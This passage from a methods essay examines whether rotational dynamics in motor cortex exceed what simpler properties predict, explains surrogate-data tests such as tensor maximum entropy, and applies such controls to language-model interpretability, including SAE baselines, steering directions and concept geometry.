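Its solutions are circles, with ω as the angular speed. In any number of dimensions, the squared length of **x** changes at a rate of 2**x**ᵀM**x**. When M is skew-symmetric, this rate is always zero because each entry's contribution cancels that of its mirror image across the diagonal. The model state therefore stays at a fixed distance from the centre and can only rotate. In six dimensions it rotates in three separate planes, each with its own speed.

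So jPCA returns a plane and a speed of rotation for almost any data. Evidence of rotation must come from how well the model fits, which Churchland and colleagues measured against the best fit of an unrestricted M. Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose one reach moves the population in a straight line from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and another moves it from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1), both at constant speed. Subtracting the average of the two changes nothing, because it is always zero. An unrestricted M fits perfectly, and the best rotation accounts for 75% of the change, even though both paths are straight.

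The straight lines would be obvious in a plot, and the monkeys' plots show curves. Churchland and colleagues also found that the leading plane captured 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together, so the method had not picked out a minor part of the data. They found no consistent rotation when they ran the same analysis on simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, on others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, or on recordings from the muscles.

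### Tuned neurons with different delays

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, pointed out that the simulated neurons had all followed the hand's velocity with the same delay, whereas in earlier recordings the delay varied between neurons with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. They simulated 200 neurons, each with a preferred direction and its own delay, during reaches in 13 directions. With realistic delays, jPCA found rotations. The leading plane held 16% of the variance, compared with 40% in a monkey recording, but the rotational model's fit relative to the unrestricted model was about as good as in the recording.

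They then looked for a control that could distinguish tuned neurons from a dynamical system. In the dynamical model, each reach sets the starting state of the whole population, which links the neurons' responses to that reach. Shuffling the reaches separately for each neuron breaks this link, so neuron 1's response to a leftward reach might be paired with neuron 2's response to an upward one. This simple shuffle removed the rotations from both models, so it could not distinguish them. It also altered the correlations between neurons, which determine what PCA finds.

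Michaels and colleagues therefore kept swapping each neuron's responses between reaches until the covariance between neurons was at least 95% similar to the original. They ran jPCA on the result and repeated the whole procedure up to 1,000 times. In the table, p is the share of shuffled datasets that fitted a rotation better than the original did.

| Data | Rotational fit relative to unrestricted fit | p |
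|---|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to velocity, with delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Neurons tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, with delays | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Neurons driven by two oscillations | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

Both sets of tuned neurons had a better fit than the monkeys' neurons, but the shuffle test distinguished them from the monkeys' neurons. This is good evidence against tuned neurons with fixed delays as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against tuning in general, because the more elaborate tuning model came fairly close to significance and a richer one might pass. Michaels and colleagues also note that the test would not detect a dynamical system in which every reach started at the same phase. The test generally reached significance only with more than 30 neurons and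 more than 8 kinds of reach.

Michaels and colleagues trained the recurrent network in the table, whose units feed back into one another, to produce hand velocities, without building in any tuning. When they fitted a velocity-tuning model to its units, the model still explained 63% of the variance on average, with a spread of delays much like that in real neurons. So the evidence that neurons represent velocity might itself be a by-product of dynamics.

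### A wave across the population

In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody had explained what individual neurons do to make the population rotate. They took one of the 2012 datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, averaged each neuron's activity over all the reaches and sorted the neurons by when they peaked. Activity ran through the sorted population like a wave. The same order held, with some jitter, in individual reaches. They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late thirds and plotted the three average rates against one another. This produced curved paths much like those of jPCA, without using jPCA.

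Sorting responses by peak time produces a diagonal band even if the peaks fall at random, so the important finding is that the order of the peaks persisted from one reach to another.

Lebedev and colleagues next simulated 218 neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron produced a single bell-shaped burst, 1 millisecond after the neuron before it (the methods section gives 10 milliseconds), with a random height in each of 108 conditions. At first jPCA returned only noise. They then made the sequence start at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the other half, and jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons fired at the same time, jPCA returned no circles, even if the start time still differed between conditions.

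The starting times matter because of the subtraction step. When every condition contains the same wave, subtracting the average across conditions removes it, leaving each neuron with a burst whose size and sign are random and unrelated to its neighbours' bursts. With two starting times, the early conditions keep half the difference between an early wave and a late one, and the late conditions keep the same difference with its sign reversed. The population activity then starts on opposite sides of the plane in the two groups and rotates in the same direction, which looks a lot like the monkey result.

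This proves that a sequence of bursts can produce circles in jPCA, but it is less clear that one did so in the recordings. Churchland and colleagues aligned their trials on the start of the movement and discarded those with unusual trajectories, so differences of 150 milliseconds in starting time seem unlikely.

Another result in the 2019 paper arguably favours the original claim. Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron in the real data. This preserves each neuron's average over reaches, and therefore the average wave, but jPCA no longer found circles unless they delayed half of the reaches by 100 milliseconds or skipped the subtraction. They attributed this to a numerical weakness in jPCA. A simpler reading is that the original rotations come from differences between reaches, as Churchland and colleagues had maintained, and that a firing order common to all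 reaches cannot explain them on its own.

Lebedev and colleagues also used ordinary regression to map the recordings onto a circle and a figure of eight, and the fits held for reaches they had left out. A good fit of this kind doesn't show that motor cortex computes with the fitted shape. This is a fair warning about regression, but jPCA has less freedom. A regression with one weight per neuron has 218 weights for each axis of the plot, while a 6-by-6 skew-symmetric matrix has 15 free numbers, and the same matrix has to fit every reach at every moment.

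### The reply and the rejoinder

*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Krishna Shenoy, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper, replies to this argument. Citing Michaels and colleagues, it argues that sequences produce rotations unlike those in the recordings. A fixed sequence also fails to describe single neurons, many of which have several peaks of activity or peak at different times in different reaches. Finally, complicated responses do not inevitably produce rotations, since the supplementary motor area, which lies upstream of motor cortex, and the muscles both have complicated responses during reaching but show no rotations.

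The point about peak times is the strongest, because it distinguishes two ideas that otherwise nearly coincide. Suppose the population really does rotate at angular speed ω. Each neuron's rate is then a weighted sum of the two coordinates of the rotation:

rᵢ(t) = aᵢ cos ωt + bᵢ sin ωt = cᵢ cos(ωt − φᵢ)

Sorting the neurons by their phase φᵢ gives a travelling wave. A rotation in which neurons have many different phases is therefore also a travelling wave, so finding one does not refute the other. The two accounts make different predictions across reaches. If the firing order and its timing are fixed, each neuron peaks at about the same time in every reach. If preparation sets the starting point of a rotation, the peaks shift from reach to reach, by half a cycle when the starting points are on opposite sides of the rotation.

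Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, one of whom led the 2019 reanalysis, answered with a comparison of 59 recordings from five datasets. They conclude that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon. A wave is sufficient but not necessary for the activity in a single condition to rotate. Whether many conditions rotate together also depends on how much the conditions differ on average compared with the variation within each one.

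They also propose a measure of rotation that needs neither PCA nor a fitted model. They compute the eigenvalues of the matrix ẊXᵀ, where X is the table of firing rates and Ẋ is its rate of change. The *gyration number* is the leading pair of eigenvalues divided by the total size of all the eigenvalues. Its imaginary part measures rotation, and its real part measures stretching or decay. Most of the reaching data scored higher on rotation than on stretching, but recordings from the supplementary motor area during grasping and most shuffled versions of the 2012 data did not.

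Skew-symmetry of ẊXᵀ alone is weak evidence of a travelling wave. Kuzmina and colleagues emphasize that a travelling wave makes this matrix almost skew-symmetric, but so does any activity that ends at the level where it began. By the product rule, the entries for neurons (i, j) and (j, i) sum to the change in rᵢrⱼ from start to finish, which is zero for such activity. The gyration number is still useful because it indicates whether one plane dominates.

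Their evidence that waves describe the data well has a similar weakness. They fitted a single burst separately to each neuron in each condition, so a good fit does not show that one wave runs through the population. They acknowledge that a single burst cannot capture neurons with several peaks. They also do not claim that the wave explains how the brain generates activity, and they think neither the wave nor the rotation reveals the underlying system.

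### Rotations without recurrent connections

Many researchers had assumed that rotations arise from recurrent connections within motor cortex. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues tested this with an artificial network that moved a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles (*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, 2021). The network received information about the arm's joints and muscles after a 50-millisecond delay. They trained it to reach for targets and to hold the arm still against sudden pushes.

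After training on reaches, the network's activity rotated, and a purely rotational model explained 70% of its rate of change. A second network, trained with all the recurrent connections removed, still learned to reach, and its activity still rotated, though the rotational fit fell to 46%. Any change over time in that network had to come from its inputs, so a feedback loop through the arm and the senses produced the rotation.

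The arm's movement may explain why. When a limb moves from one position to another and stops, it speeds up and then slows down, so plotting its velocity against its position gives a curve much like a pendulum's. When Kalidindi and colleagues had the network follow a target moving at constant speed, with no stop at the end, the rotational fit fell to 13%. This was still higher than the fit for their random comparison data, so a statistically significant rotation can be very slight.

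While monkeys resisted pushes to the arm, activity rotated in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, muscles and joints. The rotational fits were 41% in motor cortex and 49% in somatosensory cortex. It is hard to treat rotation as the signature of a circuit that generates movement when a sensory area shows it just as clearly.

Feedback from the arm can't fully explain the rotations seen during reaching, though. Churchland and colleagues had noted that about the first 150 milliseconds of the activity come before the hand moves. The rotation in that period must come from inside the nervous system, either from motor cortex or from areas connected to it.

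### Grasping and the spinal cord

If rotation were a general principle of motor cortex, it should also appear during grasping. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) tested this in monkeys trained to keep their arms still while a robot brought objects towards one hand. The monkeys shaped their fingers to grasp each of 35 objects, and the analysis used only activity from before contact. Individual neurons had varied responses, as they do in reaching, but the population activity rotated weakly or not at all. A linear model that was not restricted to rotations also fit the activity poorly.

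Suresh and colleagues tested whether jPCA was too rigid for hand movements. They cleaned up the recordings with a neural network that can learn more complicated dynamics, then checked whether the movement became easier to decode. The share of variance decoded rose from 57% to 93% for reaching but barely changed for grasping. They could not rule out that grasping involves dynamics in many more dimensions than their recordings could resolve, or that stronger input from other brain areas disrupts the motor cortex's own dynamics. Kuzmina and colleagues suggest instead that neurons fire in a fixed order for reaching but in an order that varies from grasp to grasp.

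The most recent evidence comes from the spinal cord, where earlier studies had reported rotations in turtles, cats and mice during scratching or walking. *Spinal cord population activity lacks rotational dynamics during an alternating isometric task* (Refy, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from monkeys that pushed with the wrist in two alternating directions without moving it. In motor cortex, the first two principal components explained 36% and 26% of the variance, and activity traced a loop. In the spinal cord of one monkey, they explained 56% and 17%, and activity moved back and forth along a line. Refy and colleagues think the earlier rotations came from movements that use several joints in sequence.

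That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the summary suggests. The cortical recordings came from only one monkey, and its trials were shorter, which raises the share of the second component. The ratio of the two components was 2.29 in the second spinal monkey and 1.42 in motor cortex, with overlapping confidence intervals. Refy and colleagues also attribute the cortical loop to cortical neurons preferring many different phases of the task. They use much the same explanation, that neurons fire in sequence, to discount rotations in the spinal cord during walking, yet they take the loop in cortex as a sign of a different kind of computation.

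### Pattern, surprise and cause

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. One is whether the rotations are in the data, and the sides now largely agree that they are, at least for reaching. Lebedev and colleagues saw curved paths in the principal components before they applied jPCA, and Kuzmina and colleagues state that the rotations are not an artifact of that method. For grasping, the answer depends more on how the data are processed. Kuzmina and colleagues report that widening the smoothing window from 10 to 20 milliseconds changed whether activity in somatosensory cortex showed rotations.

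The pattern should surprise someone who expects every neuron to follow the hand's velocity with the same delay, but anyone who already knows that neurons fire in a steady order should expect some kind of loop and ask only whether the differences between reaches also rotate. The shuffle by Michaels and colleagues is valuable because it makes such an expectation explicit, as does the surrogate test that Vyas and colleagues cite in their reply.

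The cause of the rotations is still unknown, and analysing the plots probably won't settle it. Connections within motor cortex, loops through other areas or the arm, and a sequence arriving from elsewhere can all produce a rotation. Churchland and colleagues said in 2012 that the circuitry was unclear. Vyas and colleagues, who favour the dynamical view, cite later work showing that motor cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to generate the patterns for skilled movements. They leave it to future research to determine how much inputs and local dynamics each contribute.

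### Searching for a shape in a language model

The same problem arises whenever a researcher chooses the form of the answer in advance. Suppose someone trains a probe on a language model's activations to place the seven days of the week around a circle. With thousands of units and only seven words, some linear map will almost certainly fit the circle perfectly, and another will put the days in alphabetical order. Testing the probe on new sentences that contain the same seven words would not help much, just as testing on new reaches did not rule out the figure of eight. A harder test would be to train the probe on five days and see where it places the other two. Another would be to predict something that the fit does not guarantee, like the constant speed of rotation in fast and slow reaches.

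Even a shape that passes these tests may have any of several causes. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, applied jPCA to recurrent networks they had trained to make decisions. They found strong rotations and concluded that these were essentially a by-product of units becoming active in sequence.

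Language models also receive their input in sequence. If a model's activations loop once per line as it processes a poem, the model may be tracking its position in the line, or each line break may be resetting the activations. The loop would look the same in both cases, but a researcher could remove the line breaks and see whether it continues. The equivalent test has been much harder in motor cortex, because neuroscientists cannot control all of its inputs.

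## How can one test whether a component exceeds what simpler properties predict?

Smooth activity, small delays and correlated neurons can each produce a striking plot. To show that a component reflects more than these simple properties, an analyst must run the same analysis on artificial data that have the same properties but no other structure. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, worked out how to generate such surrogate data for neural populations. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, an editorial on their method, describes the worry behind it, which is that structure in a population may be just what one would expect from adding up the tuning of individual neurons.

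The analyst first reduces the claim to one number, such as the share of variance in a component or the fit of a dynamical model, and computes it for the recording and for each of B surrogates. If b surrogates do at least as well as the recording, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

so a result that beats all of 99 surrogates has p = 0.01. An analyst who searched the recording for the best direction has to search every surrogate too, because the best of many directions looks good in almost any data.

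### Why an ordinary shuffle misleads

The traditional control is the simple shuffle from the dispute over rotations. It randomly reassigns each neuron's responses across conditions, independently of the other neurons.

Elsayed and Cunningham show what goes wrong with an example of two neurons, both tuned to a stimulus. One weighted sum of the two, or readout, captures 99% of the variance before the shuffle and 61% after it. The readout follows entirely from the tuning. Both neurons' responses depend on the stimulus, so they rise and fall together, and a single weighted sum is bound to capture nearly all the variance. The usual logic would still count the readout as a discovery about the population.

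For two neurons with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + |ρ|)/2. A 99% share therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and a 61% share to a correlation of 0.22. The shuffle destroyed most of the correlation, so the comparison only rules out unrelated neurons, which nobody believed they were. Shuffling time points has the same defect. It destroys smoothness, so the phantom oscillations that PCA finds in smooth data would easily pass the test.

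### Surrogates that keep the correlations

The remedy is to decide in advance which properties count as simple and to build surrogates that share them. Suppose a recording has T moments, N neurons and C conditions, and let z(t, n, c) be the firing rate after subtraction of the averages. Elsayed and Cunningham preserve the averages and three tables of covariances. The table for time is

Σ_time(t, s) = sum over all n and c of z(t, n, c) · z(s, n, c)

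The table for time has large entries wherever the activity at two moments is alike, so it captures smoothness. The table for neurons captures which neurons vary together, and the table for conditions captures which stimuli or movements evoke similar responses.

*Corrected Fisher randomization* begins with the ordinary shuffle and then repairs the damage. After shuffling each neuron's responses across conditions, the analyst forms artificial neurons as weighted sums of the shuffled ones:

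**y**(t, c) = K **x̃**(t, c)

Here **x̃** is the list of N shuffled rates and K is an N-by-N matrix of weights. A numerical search adjusts K until the three covariance tables of the artificial neurons are as close as possible to those of the recording. Each new shuffle gives a new surrogate. The test that Michaels and colleagues used on rotations was similar, but it explicitly constrained only the covariance between neurons.

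*Tensor maximum entropy* draws random tables from a probability distribution instead of shuffling the data. A tensor is a table with any number of axes, here three, and entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. Many distributions would produce tables with the same averages as the data and, in expectation, the same three covariances. The method uses the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would add structure that the analyst didn't specify.

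Since the constraints involve only averages and products of pairs, the solution is a Gaussian distribution. To see its form, take the eigenvectors of the three covariance tables, which are patterns over time, over neurons and over conditions. Every combination of pattern i over time, pattern j over neurons and pattern k over conditions gets a random strength, independent of all the others, with variance

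v(i, j, k) = 1/(αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ)

A computer solves for the numbers α, β and γ so that the variances add up to the required totals. For example, the sum of v(i, j, k) over all j and k must equal the i-th eigenvalue of the table for time. To make a surrogate, the analyst draws all the strengths at random, combines the patterns in those strengths and adds the averages back.

Each method has drawbacks. Surrogates from corrected Fisher randomization consist of real responses but match the covariances only approximately. Surrogates from tensor maximum entropy match the covariances on average over many draws, and they can include negative firing rates because they are Gaussian. Savin and Tkačik's *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls* presents maximum entropy as a general recipe for surrogates, since an analyst can add any other property as a constraint.

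Under this formula, swapping times t and s leaves the covariance unchanged, so neuron 1 now and neuron 2 later are as correlated as neuron 2 now and neuron 1 later. On average, then, no neuron in the surrogates leads another. This matters for the dispute over rotations because real neurons that fire in a consistent order do lead one another, and they could score higher than the surrogates without any further mechanism.

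### Two findings put to the test

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the framework to two published claims. Earlier work on recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex had found one readout of the population that separated stimuli and another that separated decisions, much like the demixed components of Kobak and colleagues. The decision readout was stronger than the surrogates predicted, but averages and covariances were enough to account for the stimulus readout.

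This difference would have been hard to guess from the plots. If similar stimuli evoke similar responses, the covariances between conditions already reflect that similarity, so a search through random data with the same covariances will usually find a direction that arranges the stimuli neatly.

Their other test concerned the claim that a fixed linear rule predicts how the population state in motor cortex changes from moment to moment during reaching. The rule fitted the recordings better than it fitted any of the surrogates, so smoothness, correlated neurons and similar reaches do not explain the fit, separately or together. A steady firing order might still explain it, for the reason just given.

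Other studies have since used this method. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* fits a recurrent network model to the activity that follows the end of a sound, and then to surrogate data generated by tensor maximum entropy. The model fitted the real responses significantly better than the surrogates, so its connections captured structure beyond the three kinds of correlation. However, a good fit can't show that the auditory cortex is wired like the model.

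### Limits of the test

Elsayed and Cunningham accept that a component can fail the test and still be real. The stimulus readout in prefrontal cortex failed, but it exists, and other brain areas could use it. Its failure means only that someone who already knew the averages and covariances should have expected to find it. Passing the test rules out the listed properties as an explanation but does not identify the mechanism.

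It is harder to decide which properties the surrogate data should preserve. Covariances are a natural choice because they are familiar and easy to compute, but no rule makes them simpler than a firing order. An analyst who thinks delays between neurons are mundane should preserve those too. Adding properties eventually makes the test useless, because a surrogate that preserved every property of the data would be identical to the data, and no component could exceed what the surrogate predicts.

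Calling single-neuron tuning the simpler property also assumes that tuning explains the population's dynamics. The dynamics may instead come first, with individual neurons looking tuned because they take part in them, like the units in the network that Michaels and colleagues trained. If motor cortex is similar, a population readout that fails the test might cause the very tuning that seems to explain it.

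In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries also asks whether components bring us closer to how the brain computes or are only convenient. He shows that seemingly harmless choices in the analysis can make either view appear true, and concludes that the brain probably works in both ways. His evidence for the first view comes from experiments that do not depend on dimension reduction. A surrogate test can't supply such evidence, because it compares patterns without showing which causes which.

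### Designing surrogates for a language model

A language model yields the same kind of table, with token positions in place of moments, units in place of neurons and prompts in place of conditions. Researchers could apply tensor maximum entropy to it without modifying the method. They also control the input text, so they have more options than neuroscientists do.

| What the surrogate shares with the data | One way to build it | Explanation that a pass would rule out |
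|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance of the activations | Draw random vectors from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | Some directions vary more than others |
| Token frequency | Shuffle the tokens within each text | The texts use different words |
| Position | Swap activations only between tokens at the same position in different texts | Activations change as a text goes on |
| Similarity between prompts | Swap labels only between prompts with the same topic, template and length | The prompts differ in some incidental way |

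Researchers have long shuffled tokens to study language. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) describes random shuffling as a way to keep word frequencies while destroying order, and proposes surrogates that also preserve long-range correlations. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) applies both kinds of control to token embeddings and finds that certain meanings occur in bursts along the embeddings' principal components. Neither randomly permuted tokens nor sequences with the same long-range correlations in word rank reproduced the bursts, which suggests that the order of meanings in a text matters.

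For a language model, it matters whether one shuffles the input text or the resulting activations. Shuffled text is incoherent, so the activations it produces may differ from normal ones in many ways at once. Shuffling the activation vectors after the model has run on coherent text changes only their order.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, compared activations from two language models with a stationary surrogate, whose statistics stay the same along the text. The real activations varied in more independent ways at later positions, while for the surrogate the number of independent ways stayed nearly constant. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could also explain up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 arbitrary directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture a quarter of a random vector's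 squared length. The 80% therefore has to be compared with the baseline the paper plots. These results count against the assumption, built into standard SAEs, that latents are independent from one token to the next.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of surrogate can matter. A researcher has 100 prompts from safety tests and 100 from ordinary use. A proposed "being tested" direction, found earlier on other prompts, gives the test prompts an average score of 7.0 and the ordinary prompts 4.0. But 80 of the test prompts are short, compared with 20 of the ordinary ones. In both groups, short prompts score 8 on average and long ones 3, with a standard deviation of 1 at each length.

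An ordinary shuffle of the labels gives differences that average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the observed difference of 3.0 is nearly eight standard deviations above the average. If the researcher instead swaps labels only between prompts of the same length, the differences average 3.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The observed difference is exactly what length predicts.

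Now suppose being in a test adds 0.5 to a prompt's score at either length. The observed difference rises to 3.5 and the average of the length-preserving surrogates rises to about 3.2, so the observed difference exceeds that average by nearly three standard deviations. Random activations with the same mean and covariance but no connection to the labels would not have revealed the problem with length, because they would produce differences around zero, as the ordinary shuffle does.

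### Controls that match the covariance

The most common covariance-matched control in interpretability replaces an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere, with one that matches the covariance of the activations. An isotropic direction lies mostly in parts of the space where activations hardly vary, and a model may be insensitive to changes there.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that comparing against isotropic directions had distorted an earlier result. Researchers had described SAE errors as pathological because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations and moved the activation along the difference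 between the two. These moves generally changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, though the match varied from layer to layer. Differences between pairs of real activations had a similar effect, so the mean and covariance seem to capture most of what matters for this measure.

The same control weakens some evidence that SAE latents are directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving along every kind of latent direction they tested affected the output more than moving along an isotropic direction. Compared with the covariance-matched baseline, some kinds of latent had larger effects and others had smaller ones, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity.

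Matching simple statistics is not enough to reproduce other properties. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations from the statistics and geometry of SAE latents. These resemble real activations more closely than cruder surrogates do, but they lack the plateau around a real activation, where small changes barely affect the output.

A covariance-matched control can also fail completely. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether various directions lay within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content by measuring how much of each direction the subspace captured. In a Qwen model, a single unit accounted for 59% of the variance of the activations, so nearly all random directions with the same covariance pointed along that unit. The 95th percentile of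 their projections onto the subspace was 0.92 out of a possible 1, a threshold that hardly any direction could exceed. In OLMo-3, where no unit accounted for more than 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

Dividing each unit by its standard deviation usually helps. In one case, though, two reasonable corrections gave opposite results. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the units, a direction for refusing requests projected more strongly than the controls (0.20 against 0.10). When he removed the dominant units instead, the direction projected less strongly than the controls (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). He concludes that no adjustment to the null model can fix such a case and that the measurement needs a different token position or prompt format.

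He also found a position where a negative result would have been uninformative. At the token where OLMo-3 is about to answer, activity varies in effectively about 15 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a projection of √(3/14.7), or about 0.45, onto a three-dimensional subspace. Known moral directions, each projected onto the span of the others, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.56 for random directions. Because the test missed directions known to be moral, it can't show that another direction isn't moral. Elsayed and Cunningham's warning about failed tests applies especially here, and running the test on a known positive case is an easy way to find out whether it has any power.

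### When the surrogate contains the answer

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined a steering direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The direction was the average difference in activation between paired examples that differed in sycophancy. The paper compared this direction's effect, 4.23 on its scale, with the effects of three kinds of random direction, after scaling all the directions to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

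| Random directions | What they share with the steering direction | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23, out of 320 | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Size only | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal components | The main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | The same pairs and the same averaging | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

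For the sign-randomised directions, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The steering direction narrowly failed this seemingly strictest control at their threshold of 0.01, but the four draws that beat it all had cosines above 0.80 to it, so they were nearly the same direction. In the extreme case where every pair had the same difference, random sign reversals would shorten the average but leave it on the same line, and rescaling would restore its length.

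Luo and colleagues do not say that this invalidates the test, whose validity depends on whether the two members of each pair are exchangeable under the null model. They recommend publishing how closely the random directions align with the tested direction. This seems right, because failing to beat the surrogates is much weaker evidence against a proposed feature when the surrogates contain that feature. The isotropic control has the opposite weakness. It matches so little that a direction can pass merely because it lies where activations vary.

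Covariance-matched copies can also serve as a control for SAE latents. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active latents at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M and paired each with a *knockoff*. A knockoff is a random copy designed to have the same correlations with the other latents but no further connection to the label, which here was whether a film review was positive or negative. A classifier then learned to predict the label from the latents and knockoffs together. A latent's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

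A latent unrelated to sentiment is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are false discoveries. Enkhbayar selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries. The method's formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

The approach addresses a real problem, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any label by chance. But Enkhbayar goes too far in treating the other 75% as noise and calling latents with strongly negative scores misleading. The method may have missed relevant latents because it had low power, and irrelevant latents should get some negative scores. The guarantee also requires the copies to follow the latents' true distribution, but Enkhbayar used Gaussian copies, and SAE latents are zero on most inputs.

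Permutation can also correct comparisons between models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested the claim that different networks are converging on the same representation of the world. They found that common measures of similarity rise with the width and depth of the networks being compared. After they calibrated the measures with permuted data, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but items still had largely the same close neighbours in different networks. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, also compared their results with a random baseline. They found that SAE latents active on the same texts point in similar directions far more than a random arrangement would predict.

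### Concept geometry and nonsense categories

The clearest dispute over a missing control concerns the geometry of concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea of features as directions to categories such as "animal" that have no natural opposite. They argue that a hierarchy of concepts appears as right angles. If ℓ is the vector for a concept, then

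ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

Intuitively, learning which kind of animal something is should not change how much of an animal it is. They also report that sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which generalises the triangle to more dimensions. They found both patterns in Gemma-2B, in the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. Before measuring angles, they whitened these vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction.

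*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with the original code on different concepts. One new dataset has five categories, each with roughly 100 random, unrelated objects. These categories produced the same right angles and simplices, and emotions did too. Joy was perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect the two to point in opposite directions. The patterns also appeared when random vectors replaced the trained ones.

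A made-up hierarchy shows why. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, and whitening has made their vectors a, b, c, d, e and f perpendicular to one another, each with length 1. Call the first three tokens "bleggs", and call token a a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. Using averages as concept vectors,

ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ(lant) = a

ℓ(blegg) · [ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)] = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The hierarchy is meaningless, yet it satisfies the claimed relation exactly. (The essay writes ℓ(blegg) as a sum, which gives −2 here, but Park and colleagues' formula for the vector's length gives the average.) Whitening can't make all of Gemma-2B's token vectors perpendicular, because the model has more tokens than dimensions. But two random directions in its 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a cosine that is typically only about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Simplices are just as unsurprising,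 because in a space that large, one of a handful of random points will almost never lie inside the shape formed by the others.

This criticism shows that the right angles are not evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy, though it may still have learned one. In their slides, Park and colleagues show distances in WordNet, a database of word meanings, beside the cosines between concept vectors and, as a control, the cosines between shuffled ones.

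This kind of shuffle is too weak a control, for much the same reason as in the two-neuron example. The words for mammals are also words for animals, so the two concept vectors come partly from the same data. Even lants and bleggs have a cosine of 0.58. A fairer control would be a nonsense hierarchy with the same number of levels and overlap between word lists.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between child and parent concepts. It also reports a cosine near zero between the parent and the difference that separates it from the child, and describes this orthogonality as a structural feature of the representation. But averaging could produce the same result. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the differences add up to zero, and so do their projections onto the parent.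 The cosine of 0.72 may be more informative. With ten unrelated children of equal length, the cosine between child and parent would be 1/√10, or about 0.32, although a component common to all the vectors would raise it.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) replaces the true parent with an unrelated concept as a more direct control. It applies Park and colleagues' estimation method to 120 pairs of related mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. The cosine that should be 0 was between −0.67 and −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. If the vectors have equal lengths, these values correspond to a cosine of about 0.1 between a concept and its true parent, and 0.02 between a concept and an unrelated one. The choice of vector length affects how far the values fall from 0, but it does not explain why they are almost the same for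 true and random parents.

A hierarchy that survived such a control might still have a simple explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to which words appear together in text. If so, a surrogate that preserved co-occurrence would reproduce the geometry. Whether that counts against the feature depends on whether we see co-occurrence as a simpler alternative to knowing the hierarchy or as the way a model learns it.

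## Does low-dimensional activity show that a system computes with few variables?

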